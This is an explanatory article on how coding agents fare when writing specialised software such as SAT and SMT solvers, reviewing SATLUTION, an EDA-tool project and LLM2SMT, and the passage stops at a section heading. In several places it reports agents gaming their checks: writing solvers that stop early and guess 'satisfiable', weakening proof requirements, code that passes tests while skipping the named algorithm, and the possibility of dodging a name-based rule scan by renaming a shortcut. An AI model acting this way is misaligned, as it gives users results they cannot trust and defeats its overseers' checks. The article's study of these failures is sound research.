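# Limits of Fully Automated Coding Agents on Specialised Software, and the Case for Human Steering

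## Coding agents, solvers and what can go wrong in them

A coding agent is a large language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results. Such agents can write and change whole programs, but their record on specialised software is uneven. In several well-documented projects from 2025 and 2026, agents pursued poor ideas or wrote code that crashed or returned false results, and the teams reported better results when a person directed the strategy and left the implementation to the agent. In another project, agents wrote strong programs without human steering. It is still unclear what people need to contribute and when, and the answer may depend on the kind of software.

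Software counts as specialised here when writing it takes expert knowledge, a small error can make its results worthless, and few people can review the code. Logic solvers, which decide whether a set of constraints can hold together, meet all three conditions, as do physics simulation codes and compilers that come with a proof of correctness. Artho, Biere and Seidl (2013), in *Model-Based Testing for Verification Back-ends*, describe the logic solver Lingeling as more than 20,000 lines of C with over 140 options. They thought it hardly possible to verify such code completely, because it relies on so many low-level optimisations.

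### The agent loop

The core of a coding agent is a short loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program sends the model a text containing instructions and the user's request. The model replies either with a final message or with a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. The program carries out the call, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text to the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a final message, and control then returns to the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Such an agent can be very simple. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, sketches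 a minimal one in about 90 lines of Python, with four tools: a shell, reading, writing, and search-and-replace.

The agent can correct only the faults that its commands reveal. If a faulty solver passes its tests, nothing in the loop shows the fault. The text also keeps growing with each step, but a model can take in only a limited amount at once, called its context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) points out that whole files, failed commands and long test logs all take up that space. When the window fills up, Codex and Claude Code both compress the history, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A rule such as "every negative answer needs a proof" is therefore safer in a file that the program loads at the start of every session.

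A fully automated agent works from a fixed starting instruction to the end without human input. In a semi-automated workflow, the agent does most of the work and a person intervenes at chosen points. Many developers use something like the semi-automated workflow. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, mainly when the agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) calls the choice between full autonomy and constant supervision a false dichotomy. Similarly, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* that their agents often struggled when fully automated and did best with targeted human help.

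"Human help" covers four rather different things:

- Setup is what people fix before the agent starts: the task, the rules, the tests, the checkers and the measure of success.
- Steering is input on strategy during the work, such as which idea to try or drop, with the code left to the agent.
- Diagnosis means finding a particular fault, for example telling the agent that a crash comes from memory the program has already released.
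- Session management covers restarts, time limits and the splitting of a job into batches. It may require no knowledge of the software at all.

These are working distinctions, and a real intervention can fit more than one. Someone who adds a test halfway through a run has changed the setup late, and may also have diagnosed a fault. "Drop the preprocessing, it gives wrong answers" is both diagnosis and steering. The four are still worth separating because a fully automated run can depend on a great deal of human setup.

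### Satisfiability, and how to check an answer

A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables can be true or false and decides whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. Software verification, circuit checking and the resolution of package dependencies all reduce, wholly or partly, to this problem, as Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, note. The usual input is a list of clauses. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and every clause has to hold at once. For example:

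(x or y), (not x or y), (not y or z)

The clauses (x or y) and (not x or y) hold when y is true, and (not y or z) holds when z is true. Setting y and z to true therefore satisfies the formula, whatever the value of x, so the formula is satisfiable, or SAT. Anyone can confirm this by substituting the values in a single pass over the clauses, without knowing how the solver found them.

Now suppose that a bug loses the literal z, so that the last clause becomes (not y). If y is false, one of the other two clauses fails whatever x is, so y must be true. But the damaged clause requires y to be false. The solver reports UNSAT, meaning that no assignment works, which is correct for the formula in its memory but not for the one in the file. Losing any one of the other five literals leaves the formula satisfiable, so a bug that drops one literal at random would change the answer only one time in six.

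Something similar happened in one of the agent-written solvers that Green and colleagues tested. The solver read each line into a 64 KiB buffer, and when a minus sign fell at the edge of the buffer, the solver dropped it and made a negative literal positive. In the small formula, the same error could turn (not y or z) into (y or z), and the solver might then return y true and z false. Substituting those values into the original clause makes it false, which exposes the error. In the real case, too, an independent verifier rejected the result.

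An UNSAT answer means that no assignment satisfies the formula, so the user has no solution to substitute and check. The number of assignments to rule out doubles with each variable, from eight for three variables to more than a million for twenty. The solver therefore has to supply a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. Adding the clause (not z) to the example makes it unsatisfiable, and the proof takes three steps. First, (x or y) and (not x or y) imply y. Next, y and (not y or z) imply z. Finally, z contradicts (not z). A checker confirms that each step follows from what came before, so the user doesn't have to trust the solver.

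The SAT Competition, an annual contest between solvers, depends on this arrangement, and its 2026 rules require every solver in the main track to write such proofs. Checking can be slow, because a proof may be very long. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that solvers had 5,000 seconds for each formula and the checking tools had 45,000. If the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved. Checkers can also have bugs. When Green and colleagues ran their solvers on unfamiliar kinds of formulas, seven pairings of solver and formula family led to rejected results. Six of those rejections came from a fault in a checker's front end, which nobody had formally verified. This fault was relatively safe, because it made the checker reject correct results rather than accept wrong ones.

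### How a solver searches

Large formulas have too many possible assignments to try one by one, so most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) divides into decisions, propagation, conflict analysis and restarts. The three-clause formula can illustrate most of these parts.

1. Decide. The solver picks a variable and a value, say y = false.
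2. Propagate. With y false, (x or y) can hold only if x is true, so the solver sets x to true.
3. Learn. Now (not x or y) is false, which is a conflict. The solver traces the cause back to y = false and adds a new clause that rules it out, namely (y).
4. Resume. The solver undoes the decision. The new clause makes y true, (not y or z) then makes z true, and every clause holds.

On larger formulas, the solver also restarts occasionally, discarding its current assignments but keeping its most useful learned clauses (*G-RRM*, 2026).

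Each learned clause follows from the original formula, as *Dsat* (2026) states, so adding it removes no solutions and the search still gives correct answers. A single wrong sign breaks this guarantee. If the analysis recorded (not y) instead of (y), the solver would set y to false with no decision left to undo, run into the same conflict and report UNSAT. In a formula with thousands of clauses, the false clause can survive restarts and contribute to further learned clauses, so the wrong answer can appear far from the faulty line of code.

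Mistakes in other parts of the solver do less harm. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) contrasts propagation and learning, which are much the same in different solvers, with the policies for choosing variables and restarting, which vary a lot and are crucial for speed. A poor choice of variable wastes time but cannot by itself make an answer false, whereas an edit to the learning code can. A reviewer who does not know solvers well may see both changes as equally harmless.

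Even a long-used test suite can miss small faults in a solver. Artho and colleagues made 963 random changes to the core of Lingeling, each of which deleted a line or inserted a command to abort. Of the changed versions, 681 still compiled, and at least one testing method provoked a failure in 404 of those. A regression suite of 93 formulas, which solver developers had used for many years, exposed 354 of the 404 and missed 50, about one in eight. No method found a failure in the other 277 versions within the time limit, so it is unclear how many of those changes were harmless and how many were hidden faults. Random deletions are cruder than most mistakes in plausible-looking code, so a fixed suite could well miss a larger share of the faults in an agent's edits.

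### Four kinds of failure

A crash is the easiest failure to notice, because the program stops and the user gets no answer. It often happens when the program reads or writes memory it should not, and the operating system stops it with a segmentation fault. Finding the cause can still take expert work, since the faulty write may happen long before the crash.

A slow answer is also visible but harder to interpret, because the formula may be hard or the last edit may have made a heuristic worse. The only way to tell is to compare the solver with an earlier version or with another solver.

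A solver's wrong answer looks like a right one until somebody checks it. *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging* (Paxian and Biere, 2026) ranks wrong results as the most severe failures, followed by crashes and then performance problems. The paper studies solvers for MaxSAT, a variant of SAT that asks for an assignment satisfying as many clauses as possible, or those with the greatest total weight. One solver reported an optimum with a matching assignment and a certificate that its own verifier accepted, but a second solver found a better solution. Certificates greatly reduce the room for undetected errors, but this case is a good reason to keep comparing solvers with one another as well.

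Code that passes its tests but implements a different algorithm is harder still to spot, because every answer it gives may be correct. *AutoSAT* (2024), a paper on improving SAT solvers with language models, includes a listing that shows what this can look like. A function named "analyzeConflict" has a comment above it describing the creation of a new clause, but the body only copies the clause that has just failed. In the example above it would "learn" (not x or y), which the formula already contains. The copy makes no answer false, but the solver learns nothing from it, so the search loses the clause learning that the method is named after. A comment in this listing marks the step as a simplification, but an agent's code may have no such comment. A proof checker would not detect the problem, and neither would tests on a few small formulas. Finding it takes a run on hard formulas or a reader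 who knows what conflict analysis should do.

### Fuzzing and delta-debugging

Solver developers were looking for hidden failures long before agents wrote code. Their main method is fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs to expose crashes and wrong answers. *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers* (Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere, 2010) used fuzzing to find crashes, invalid assignments and incorrect SAT or UNSAT results. An input that triggers a failure may contain tens of thousands of clauses, too many for a person to step through, so developers combine fuzzing with delta-debugging, which automatically shrinks the input while preserving the failure.

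Paxian and Biere illustrate the shrinking with a failing formula of eight clauses. The tool first tries removing each half, but the failure disappears both times, so it keeps all eight. It then tries pairs. The failure still occurs without clauses 3 and 4, and then without 7 and 8 as well, so the tool removes all four. Finally it tries single clauses and removes clause 1. This leaves clauses 2, 5 and 6, few enough for a developer to trace the solver's steps by hand. The procedure is greedy, so a smaller failing formula may exist.

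The same authors fuzzed 43 solvers from recent MaxSAT competitions for 100 hours and found previously unknown failures in almost all of them. Experts had written these solvers, so bugs are not limited to solvers written by agents. The organisers of the 2024 MaxSAT Evaluation made a suite of the shrunken inputs a compulsory check, which helped cut average failure rates by more than half. Such tools belong in a coding agent's setup because, once a person has installed them, they can give the agent small failing inputs with no further human effort.

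### Measuring speed with PAR-2

To improve a solver step by step, an agent needs a measure of success, and the usual one is PAR-2, short for penalised average runtime. A formula that the solver answers correctly within the time limit counts as its runtime in seconds. Any other formula counts as twice the limit. The score is the average, and lower is better. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, runs of 100, 900 and 3,000 seconds and one timeout give

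(100 + 900 + 3,000 + 2 × 5,000) / 4 = 3,500.

The timeout alone contributes 10,000 of the 14,000 seconds in the sum. If a new version solved the formula that timed out in 4,900 seconds, the score would fall to 2,225, whereas halving the 100-second run would improve it by only 12.5 points. The 2025 main track winner scored 2,264.73 and solved 327 of 400 formulas, according to Codel and colleagues. The 73 unsolved formulas account for 1,825 of those points, about four-fifths. Scores are comparable only between runs with the same formulas and the same limit.

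Under the definition of PAR-2 that Green and colleagues use, a crash, a wrong answer and a timeout are all scored as twice the time limit, so a solver does not improve its average by reporting "unknown" instead of a false UNSAT. The competition deals with this through a separate rule. According to Codel and colleagues, it disqualifies a solver that gives an incorrect assignment or answers UNSAT on a formula known to be satisfiable.

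## SATLUTION: evolving a SAT solver with and without human help

The first teams to improve SAT solvers with language models let the model change only a small part of the program. In 2024 the AutoSAT team asked models for a complete solver and got a basic search procedure that was too simple to compete. The team then gave the model EasySAT, an existing solver with about 500 lines of C++, and let it rewrite nine functions, such as those that decide when to restart and which learned clauses to delete. Kissat, a leading solver on which many competition entries build, takes up about 50 times as much of a model's context window, and the team found its code too tangled for a model to modify. For AutoModSAT, in 2025, researchers wrote a new, modular solver and let the model change seven of its functions. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* reports that AutoModSAT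 improved on Kissat and CaDiCaL, another leading solver, by more than 30% on average across 11 sets of formulas, with a separate solver for each set. But limiting the model to seven functions ruled out some improvements. On one set, ordinary parameter tuning made Kissat far better than AutoModSAT, mainly by switching off two preprocessing steps, and none of the seven functions controlled preprocessing.

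SATLUTION, which Yu and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA described in September 2025, lifted this restriction. Its agents could change any part of a solver, across hundreds of files and tens of thousands of lines of C and C++. They started from five solvers in the 2024 SAT Competition and could combine ideas from all of them, but the team didn't allow them to simply run several solvers side by side and take the first answer. Every version had to remain a single-threaded program that writes proof certificates.

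### One cycle, step by step

SATLUTION works in cycles, each aimed at improving the current best solver. Two Claude models from Anthropic do the planning and coding inside Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents. Cursor also gives both models a set of written rules.

1. Planning. The planning agent reads the record of earlier changes, scores and failures and proposes the next modification. In the first cycle there is no such record, so it works from the code of the five starting solvers and their 2024 results. Each version comes with a file that states what the change should achieve, and why.
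2. Coding. The coding agent edits the solver, updates the build files and repairs compilation errors.
3. Rule check. A script confirms that the required documents exist and searches the code for forbidden patterns, such as memory allocation outside Kissat's own routines.
4. Smoke test. The system compiles the solver and runs it on 115 trivial formulas from Kissat's repository. A crash or a wrong answer ends the attempt, and the coding agent receives a description of the fault, for example that a segmentation fault occurred in preprocessing.
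5. Correctness check. The solver runs on a larger set of past competition formulas with known answers. The system verifies every assignment, and an external checker verifies every proof certificate.
6. Timing. The solver runs on all 400 formulas of the 2024 competition. The cluster has 800 nodes, enough to run two versions at once with one formula per node, so a round takes about as long as the 5,000-second limit for a single formula.
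7. Feedback and new rules. The agents receive the number of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas solved, the number solved within various shorter limits, the memory use and a count of formulas that none of the comparison solvers could solve. A version that beats the current champion replaces it. Another script looks through the cycle's errors for new kinds of failure and adds rules against them.

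At first, Yu and colleagues validated answers only after the full timing run, so a faulty version wasted at least an hour and a half, and its misleading scores fed into later cycles. The smoke test and the correctness check save that time by letting the agents find faults without waiting for the cluster. No version that passed both gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

The growing rulebook is a weaker safeguard than the checker. One script the team published searches the code for names such as "predictive_sat" and "early_termination" to detect solvers that guess their answers. An agent could pass this scan by renaming the shortcut, although a guessed UNSAT would still fail because it would lack a valid proof. The team also found that the agents followed rules written as shell commands better than rules written in plain English.

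The feedback influenced which kind of solver emerged. In the early cycles, the main figure was the total number of formulas solved, and the agents mostly improved the solver on unsatisfiable ones. The team held back the PAR-2 score until after cycle 33 to keep the agents from finding odd tricks to improve that one number. Once the feedback included PAR-2 and more detailed counts, the agents turned to satisfiable formulas of medium and high difficulty. Yu and colleagues explain that gains on satisfiable formulas weigh slightly more in the overall average. The official 2025 results fit this explanation. According to Codel and colleagues, the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved ten more satisfiable formulas than the runner-up, Kissat-public, and four fewer unsatisfiable ones.

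The team had thus redirected the work without suggesting any ideas to the agents, and the effect is hard to distinguish from that of steering.

### Failures with and without the fixed rules

Yu and colleagues counted 24 bad versions of the solver over 70 cycles. Eleven crashed with segmentation faults on some of the 400 competition formulas, four failed functional or proof validation, and nine were much slower than before. The system detected these failures itself and dropped the versions from further development. Since the crashes appeared on competition formulas, the 115 trivial formulas had probably not triggered them. A tiny formula may never fill a buffer or force the solver to delete old clauses.

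The count can't give a failure rate because the total number of versions tested is unclear. A round on the cluster could test two versions, so there may have been well over 70. It is also unclear whether the 24 include attempts that crashed in the smoke test and went straight back to the coding agent.

Agents that relied only on rules from the automatic revision did consistently worse than agents that began with the fixed rules that the team wrote at the start. In a preliminary trial of 20 cycles, seven failed and eight produced a significantly slower solver, so at most five were useful. The agents tried ideas that look plausible but undermine the solver's guarantees. Some versions stopped early and predicted that the formula was satisfiable, and others weakened the requirement to produce a proof. The fixed rules prohibit such shortcuts and any optimisation for particular formulas. They also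 contain some elementary knowledge about restarts, preprocessing and clause learning.

This trial is the closest thing in the paper to a controlled comparison, though it tests setup rather than steering. The comparison is loose because the trial took place during preliminary exploration, when other parts of the system may also have been less developed, and because the 70-cycle run included an unknown amount of human help. Still, 15 of the 20 cycles were bad, and many of the failures were of the kind that the rules prohibit, so the rules probably made a difference.

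### Results and cost

On the 2024 formulas, which the agents used as training material, the PAR-2 score fell quickly in the first five to ten cycles as they combined the strengths of the five starting solvers, then fell more slowly. At around cycle 50, the evolved solver overtook the 2025 competition winner on these formulas. The 400 formulas of the 2025 competition were a more meaningful test because they had played no part in the development. Yu and colleagues ran their three best versions and that year's top two solvers on them.

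| Solver | Formulas solved, official 2025 results | Formulas solved, rerun by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Three evolved solvers | not in the official results | 347, 345 and 344 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (first place) | 327 | 334 |
| Kissat-public (second place) | 321 | 331 |

The figures for all the evolved solvers come from the team's own rerun. Both competitors solved more formulas in the rerun than in the competition, seven and ten more, which the team attributes to different hardware. Memory may have mattered, since Codel and colleagues report that the official machines had only 30 GB and that several runs crashed when they reached 20 GB. All five solvers ran on the same cluster in the rerun, so the hardware gave none of them an obvious advantage. Still, the evolved solvers' lead of 10 to 13 formulas over the winner is not much larger than the competitors' gains from one set of machines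 to the other. If the team picked its three best versions by their 2025 scores, the lead is also partly due to luck.

The abstract calls the defeated competitors "human-designed winners", which is only partly right. Green and colleagues point out that AE-Kissat-MAB was itself developed with language models, and Yu and colleagues also call it an evolved solver elsewhere in their paper. Kissat-public is probably the better human benchmark, and the best evolved solver beat it by 16 formulas.

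The SAT Competition now offers a formal outside test of such solvers. Its *Competition Tracks* lists separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. These solvers face the same rules and limits as other entries, but they compete for their own awards and cannot win the regular prizes.

The language models cost $1,938, and the timing runs took about 90,000 CPU hours, worth $9,000 to $13,500 at cloud prices. Yu and colleagues compare this total, under $20,000 over a matter of weeks, with the months of expert labour that a competitive solver usually takes. Their figure excludes the time they spent writing parts by hand and helping during the run. It also excludes the work that went into the five starting solvers, though the paper opens with a tribute to the people who did it.

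### What people did

The paper's title calls the process autonomous. The abstract describes agents that evolve solvers under correctness checks and runtime feedback, and it does not mention human help. In a discussion section after the references, Yu and colleagues explain why the agents struggled in the fully automated mode, which the team nicknamed "YOLO mode", and why a semi-automated workflow proved more effective.

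Some of the trouble came from the agents' tendency to write solvers that failed the SAT and UNSAT checks or had deep memory errors. The authors state that human intervention "remained critical to preserve progress". They also note that the system detected bad versions automatically, but detecting a fault is a different task from repairing it. An agent that cannot find the faulty line may keep attempting repairs that fail, or abandon a good idea because its first implementation was faulty.

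The agents also had trouble choosing what to try. They planned concrete programming tasks well but lacked domain knowledge "at the idea level", especially on the finer points of SAT solving. In the later stages, the team therefore began to steer the agents' reasoning directly, choosing the higher-level strategy and leaving the implementation to the agents. The claim that people should supply the strategy and agents the code originated with this arrangement, which Yu and colleagues call a practical balance between the strengths of automated coding and its current weakness in reasoning about the domain.

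The discussion gives no example of a strategy that came from a person, but the paper's list of techniques from the run shows the kind of decision involved. One technique is vivification, which tries to shorten clauses so that they rule out more. Used aggressively, it sped up proofs of unsatisfiability but slowed down the search for satisfying assignments. Later versions added a controller that adjusts the amount of vivification while the solver runs, based on how many literals it removes per clause examined. Either a person who knew solvers or an agent that had read the timing results could have proposed this controller.

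Symmetry breaking raises the same question. It adds constraints that stop the solver from searching symmetric copies of a case it has already ruled out. One of the five starting solvers already included the technique, and it was promising. The winner of the competition's main track in 2026 also combined Kissat with a symmetry-breaking tool, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news item from the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes. Yu and colleagues present both techniques as knowledge that emerged from the evolution, without separating people's ideas from the agents'.

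The people who steered the agents were not specialists in SAT solvers either. SATLUTION describes the team's knowledge of solver internals as limited and gives this as a reason for writing down explicit rules at the start. The agents may therefore have lacked something fairly general, such as a sense of which results look suspicious or when a line of work has stopped producing improvements. If so, useful steering required less expertise than the phrase "domain knowledge" suggests.

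Besides these interventions, people contributed much of the setup by hand:

- the checker, which the authors call indispensable and which they thought agents could not yet build with enough rigour
- the evaluator, which spreads the formulas over the cluster and collects the results
- the program that turns those results into feedback and rewards for the agents
- the feedback from the correctness check (an agent wrote the feedback from the smoke test)
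- the initial rules, which the team refined by trying out different wordings
- the choice of the five starting solvers

The agents also did a large share of the work. They changed 12,774 lines of C and C++ in the solvers and wrote about 20,000 lines of Python for their analyses. They also took over part of the rule-writing, though perhaps not from the beginning, since a checklist in the published rule files lists automatic rule revision as still awaiting its first test at cycle 27.

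"Autonomous" is therefore a reasonable description of a single cycle in which nobody intervened, since the agents planned the change, wrote it and reacted to the results, but it does not describe the whole project well.

### Whether steering made the difference

The discussion section's account of the human role is credible. Yu and colleagues had watched the system work for weeks, and they had little reason to exaggerate that role, because acknowledging it weakens their main claim. It is much harder to tell how much the steering contributed.

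The team did not compare the two modes in a proper test, which would run each several times from the same solvers, rules and budget. Its main run mixed the two, and it published neither a log of the interventions nor an estimate of what steering had added. Without the dates of the interventions, it is especially hard to separate their effects from those of other changes during the run. PAR-2 was added to the feedback after cycle 33, and the rulebook kept growing. When the solver overtook the 2025 winner at around cycle 50, the cause could have been a human suggestion, the new measure, better rules or the accumulation of small improvements.

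Removing individual techniques from the final solver and measuring the loss would have helped a little. The paper calls such tests difficult because the changes added more than 10,000 lines and the new parts depended heavily on one another. Even a successful test would show only which techniques mattered, not who had thought of them.

The account also combines help with faults and help with strategy, which have different implications. If most of the benefit came from people tracking down memory errors, fuzzing and delta-debugging might have replaced much of this help, since SATLUTION's checks ran on fixed sets of formulas. Such tools would not be enough if people mainly helped by choosing better ideas. The published evidence fits either explanation, or a mixture of both.

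Steering can also do harm, because a person may drop an idea too early or push the agents towards a familiar technique when an unfamiliar one would have worked better. Without an unsteered run of the same length, nobody can tell what these agents would have found alone. Other teams have since tested more directly whether people or models choose better ideas.

SATLUTION's results also depend on its models, which were versions of Claude from 2025, and limits found with one generation of models can quickly become outdated. The AutoSAT team found early on that models could not write a competitive solver from scratch. The journal version of *AutoSAT*, from July 2026, repeats this claim, but its experiments used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. By September 2026, Green and colleagues had reported strong specialised solvers that agents wrote from scratch without human steering. The weakness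 "at the idea level" may have shrunk too, but the SATLUTION run cannot settle whether it has.

### The same group's work on chip-design tools

Two of the four researchers behind SATLUTION later applied the method to chip design. In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) let agents modify ABC, a widely used program for logic synthesis. Logic synthesis turns a description of what a circuit should compute into a network of gates that is as small and fast as possible. Their copy of ABC has more than 1.2 million lines of C, far more than any SAT solver. One planning agent directed three coding agents, each confined to its own part of the program, and all four ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

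The checking followed the same principle as in SATLUTION. After every change, an equivalence checker tested whether the optimised circuits still computed the same functions as the originals before the system measured their size and delay. The fully evolved version scored 8.3% better than the version the agents started from.

This run was designed to involve people less. They guided only the first cycle, for which they wrote a structured tutorial on ABC and explanations of common synthesis procedures. After that, the agents planned and carried out every step, and a person stepped in to help diagnose problems only when more than ten attempts in a row had failed to compile or failed the equivalence check. Yu and Ren do not report how often this happened.

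This run does not show that steering had become unnecessary in the meantime, because it was probably much shorter than SATLUTION's 70 cycles. The models cost about $2,400 in total, including about $1,400 for the initial study of the code. At $60 to $80 per cycle, the remaining $1,000 would pay for roughly 12 to 17 cycles. People began to steer SATLUTION in the later stages of its run, when the easy gains were gone.

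The team also knew this field far better. Before the first cycle, an agent surveyed existing research tools and recommended building on two of them, FlowTune and Orchestration, which were the product of years of human work on exactly this problem. Yu had co-authored the research behind both. ABC with these components scored about 17% better than plain ABC, roughly twice the gain from all the evolution that followed.

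The agents also still struggled with new ideas. They were good at adjusting neglected thresholds and refining methods when ABC's code already had an example to follow. Their attempts at entirely new algorithms failed more often, typically because of compilation errors, segmentation faults or subtle mistakes that they could not debug themselves. Yu and Ren conclude that agents currently perform well only with enough domain knowledge to guide them. People provided part of that guidance during the SATLUTION run, whereas for ABC they put most of it into the tutorial and the starting code.

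## LLM2SMT and primo: two SMT solvers written by agents under human supervision

SATLUTION's agents began with five finished competition solvers. In 2026, Mikoláš Janota of the Czech Technical University and two colleagues instead had agents write two SMT solvers from scratch. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) described the first in March, and *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (Janota and Jakubův, 2026) described the second, primo, in September. People wrote none of the code for either solver, but they supervised the agents closely, and both papers record much of what the supervisors had to contribute.

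The agents had expert supervision. Janota has worked on automated reasoning for more than 16 years and contributes to cvc5, a leading SMT solver, according to *Home Page of Mikoláš Janota*. The SATLUTION team, by contrast, described its knowledge of solver internals as limited.

### How an SMT solver divides the work

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. Like a SAT formula, an SMT formula joins statements with "and", "or" and "not", but its statements can be about numbers, equality, arrays or other things that a SAT solver cannot interpret. A theory defines what these statements mean. In the usual design, a SAT engine handles the logical connectives and a theory solver handles the meaning of the statements. Dutertre's *Yices 2.2* describes a program of this kind with one SAT engine and four theory solvers, which it combines as the problem requires.

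In *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, Bjørner and Nachmanson illustrate the cooperation with a small arithmetic formula. They work on z3, Microsoft's widely used SMT solver.

(x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0

1. Abstract. The solver replaces each statement with a true/false variable: p for x > 0, q for y > 0 and r for x + y < 0. The SAT engine works only on (p or q) and r.
2. Guess. The engine has to make r true. Suppose it also makes p and q true, which satisfies the abstract formula.
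3. Check. The theory solver receives x > 0, y > 0 and x + y < 0. Two positive numbers cannot have a negative sum, so it reports a conflict.
4. Learn. The theory solver returns the clause (not p or not q or not r), called a theory lemma, and the engine adds it to the formula.
5. Repair. The engine keeps p and r true and makes q false. The theory solver finds suitable values, such as x = 1 and y = −2, and the answer is SAT.

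The theory solver can also prevent wrong guesses by the engine through theory propagation. Once p and r are true, it can deduce that q must be false and pass this to the engine. However, searching for such deductions takes time.

A false theory lemma can lead to a false UNSAT, as a false learned clause can in a SAT solver, because the engine adds the lemma to its other clauses. An SMT solver also has a source of error that a SAT solver lacks, because each variable must have the same meaning in its SAT engine and its theory solver.

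LLM2SMT handles equality with uninterpreted functions, where the only assumption about a function f is that equal inputs give equal outputs. Its theory solver uses congruence closure, which groups equal expressions. Given the statements a = b, f(a) = c, f(b) = d and c ≠ d, the method puts a and b in one group. f(a) and f(b) must then be equal, so c and d also end up in the same group. This contradicts c ≠ d, so the theory solver returns a lemma that the four statements cannot all hold.

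### The first version of LLM2SMT and its repairs

Janota and Olšák used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Their opening prompt specified the programming language, the parser generator, the build system, a test directory and the interface to the SAT engine. They also gave the agent a research paper on congruence closure to implement. The setup therefore included the architecture and the central algorithm. After that, the researchers looked at the code only briefly and tested the solver from the outside.

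The agent described SMT solving correctly in general terms, but its first solver had elementary faults.

| Fault | Human input |
|---|---|
| The solver did not handle "and", "or" and "not" at all | A pointer to the official specification of these connectives |
| "Exclusive or" did not accept longer lists of arguments | An explicit prompt, once somebody had noticed |
| The agent wrote a rudimentary SAT engine instead of using CaDiCaL | A second, explicit prompt to connect CaDiCaL |
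| Test runs had no time limit and continued unnoticed in the background | A permanent instruction to start every run with a timeout |
| The preprocessor did not simplify t = t to "true" | A quick look at the code, which revealed the gap |

Most of these repairs needed little strategic thought. The specification was part of the setup but arrived late, and the timeout rule was session management. The trouble with the SAT engine may also have come partly from the wording of the opening prompt, which, as the paper prints it, names the interface IPASIR-UP but not CaDiCaL, the solver behind it. Once the request was explicit, the agent made the connection easily.

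The missing simplification was harder to detect by testing, because a solver that keeps t = t in the formula still gives correct answers and only does unnecessary work. The preprocessor also failed to reduce "if C then t else t" to t. Noticing these omissions took a person who knew what such code normally contains.

A more dangerous fault occurred between LLM2SMT's SAT engine and its theory solver. SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, allows a true/false statement to be the argument of a function, as in f(x > 0), so both components must handle the statement. LLM2SMT represented "true" and "false" as two special terms, but nothing stopped the SAT engine from making one statement equal to both. This made the two terms equal to each other and produced false UNSAT answers. The agent fixed the fault by adding a clause that prevents a statement from equaling both terms.

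The agent could usually make such repairs alone once it had an input that triggered a wrong answer. Janota and Olšák therefore told it to write a random formula generator and a script that compared its solver's results with a reference solver's. They also recommend delta-debugging. Without these tools, the agent traced bugs step by step, which worked but used many more tokens. *We Built a Competitive SMT Solver with Zero Human-Written Code*, the project's blog post, says that finding the failing example was the hard part. SATLUTION left open how much human help with faults such tools could replace. In LLM2SMT they seem to have replaced much of it, though a person had to ask for them first.

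### The equational diamond

The clearest case of steering in the project concerns a family of benchmark formulas called equational diamonds. Two linked diamonds look like this:

(x1 = y1 and y1 = x2) or (x1 = z1 and z1 = x2)

(x2 = y2 and y2 = x3) or (x2 = z2 and z2 = x3)

x1 ≠ x3

Each diamond has two routes between its ends, one through y and one through z, and either route makes the ends equal. So x1 equals x2, x2 equals x3, and the last line cannot be true.

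This is hard for the solver because its SAT engine can use only statements that occur in the formula, and x1 = x2 is not one of them. Suppose the engine chooses the route through y1 and then the one through y2. The theory solver derives x1 = x3, reports a conflict and returns a lemma that excludes this pair of routes. The lemma does not contain z1 or z2, so the engine still has to try y1 with z2, z1 with y2, and z1 with z2, and each attempt produces another lemma. With n diamonds there are 2^n combinations, or about 10^30 for a hundred diamonds.

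Janota and Olšák described the pattern to the agent, named the benchmark family, said that it caused trouble for this type of solver and asked for a preprocessing technique that would avoid the exponential growth. They chose the target and the part of the solver to change, but left the method open. The agent came up with the following procedure:

1. For each branch of an "or", work out all the equalities that follow from it.
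2. Keep only those that follow from every branch.
3. Add them to the formula as facts.

In the formula (x = y and y = z) or (x = w and w = z), the first branch puts x, y and z in one group, which gives x = y, y = z and x = z. The second puts x, w and z in one group, which gives x = w, w = z and x = z. Only x = z appears in both lists. At least one branch must hold, so the solver can safely add x = z.

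For a chain of n diamonds, the procedure adds the n equalities x1 = x2, x2 = x3 and so on. From these, the theory solver deduces that the first and last variables are equal and reaches the contradiction without trying any routes. With this change, LLM2SMT solved the diamond benchmarks instantly.

The blog post says that the agent devised the technique on its own, but the idea was not new. *Accelerating lemma learning using joins*, a 2008 slide deck by Bjørner, de Moura and Dutertre, explains that diamonds take exponential time if lemmas contain no new statements. It calls keeping what two branches have in common a "join" and illustrates this with almost the same equalities. RWTH Aachen's *Practical Course* (2019) set the problem as a student exercise and suggested that adding such a hidden equality at the start might make a solver much faster. The idea may well have been in the model's training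 data.

Even so, the agent found a suitable method that was not in the prompt. The human may have made the harder contribution by recognising that a group of slow benchmarks had a common cause and that preprocessing was a good place to deal with it. Janota and Olšák did not test whether the agent could have worked this out from a list of timeouts.

### Nearly as many solved formulas as z3

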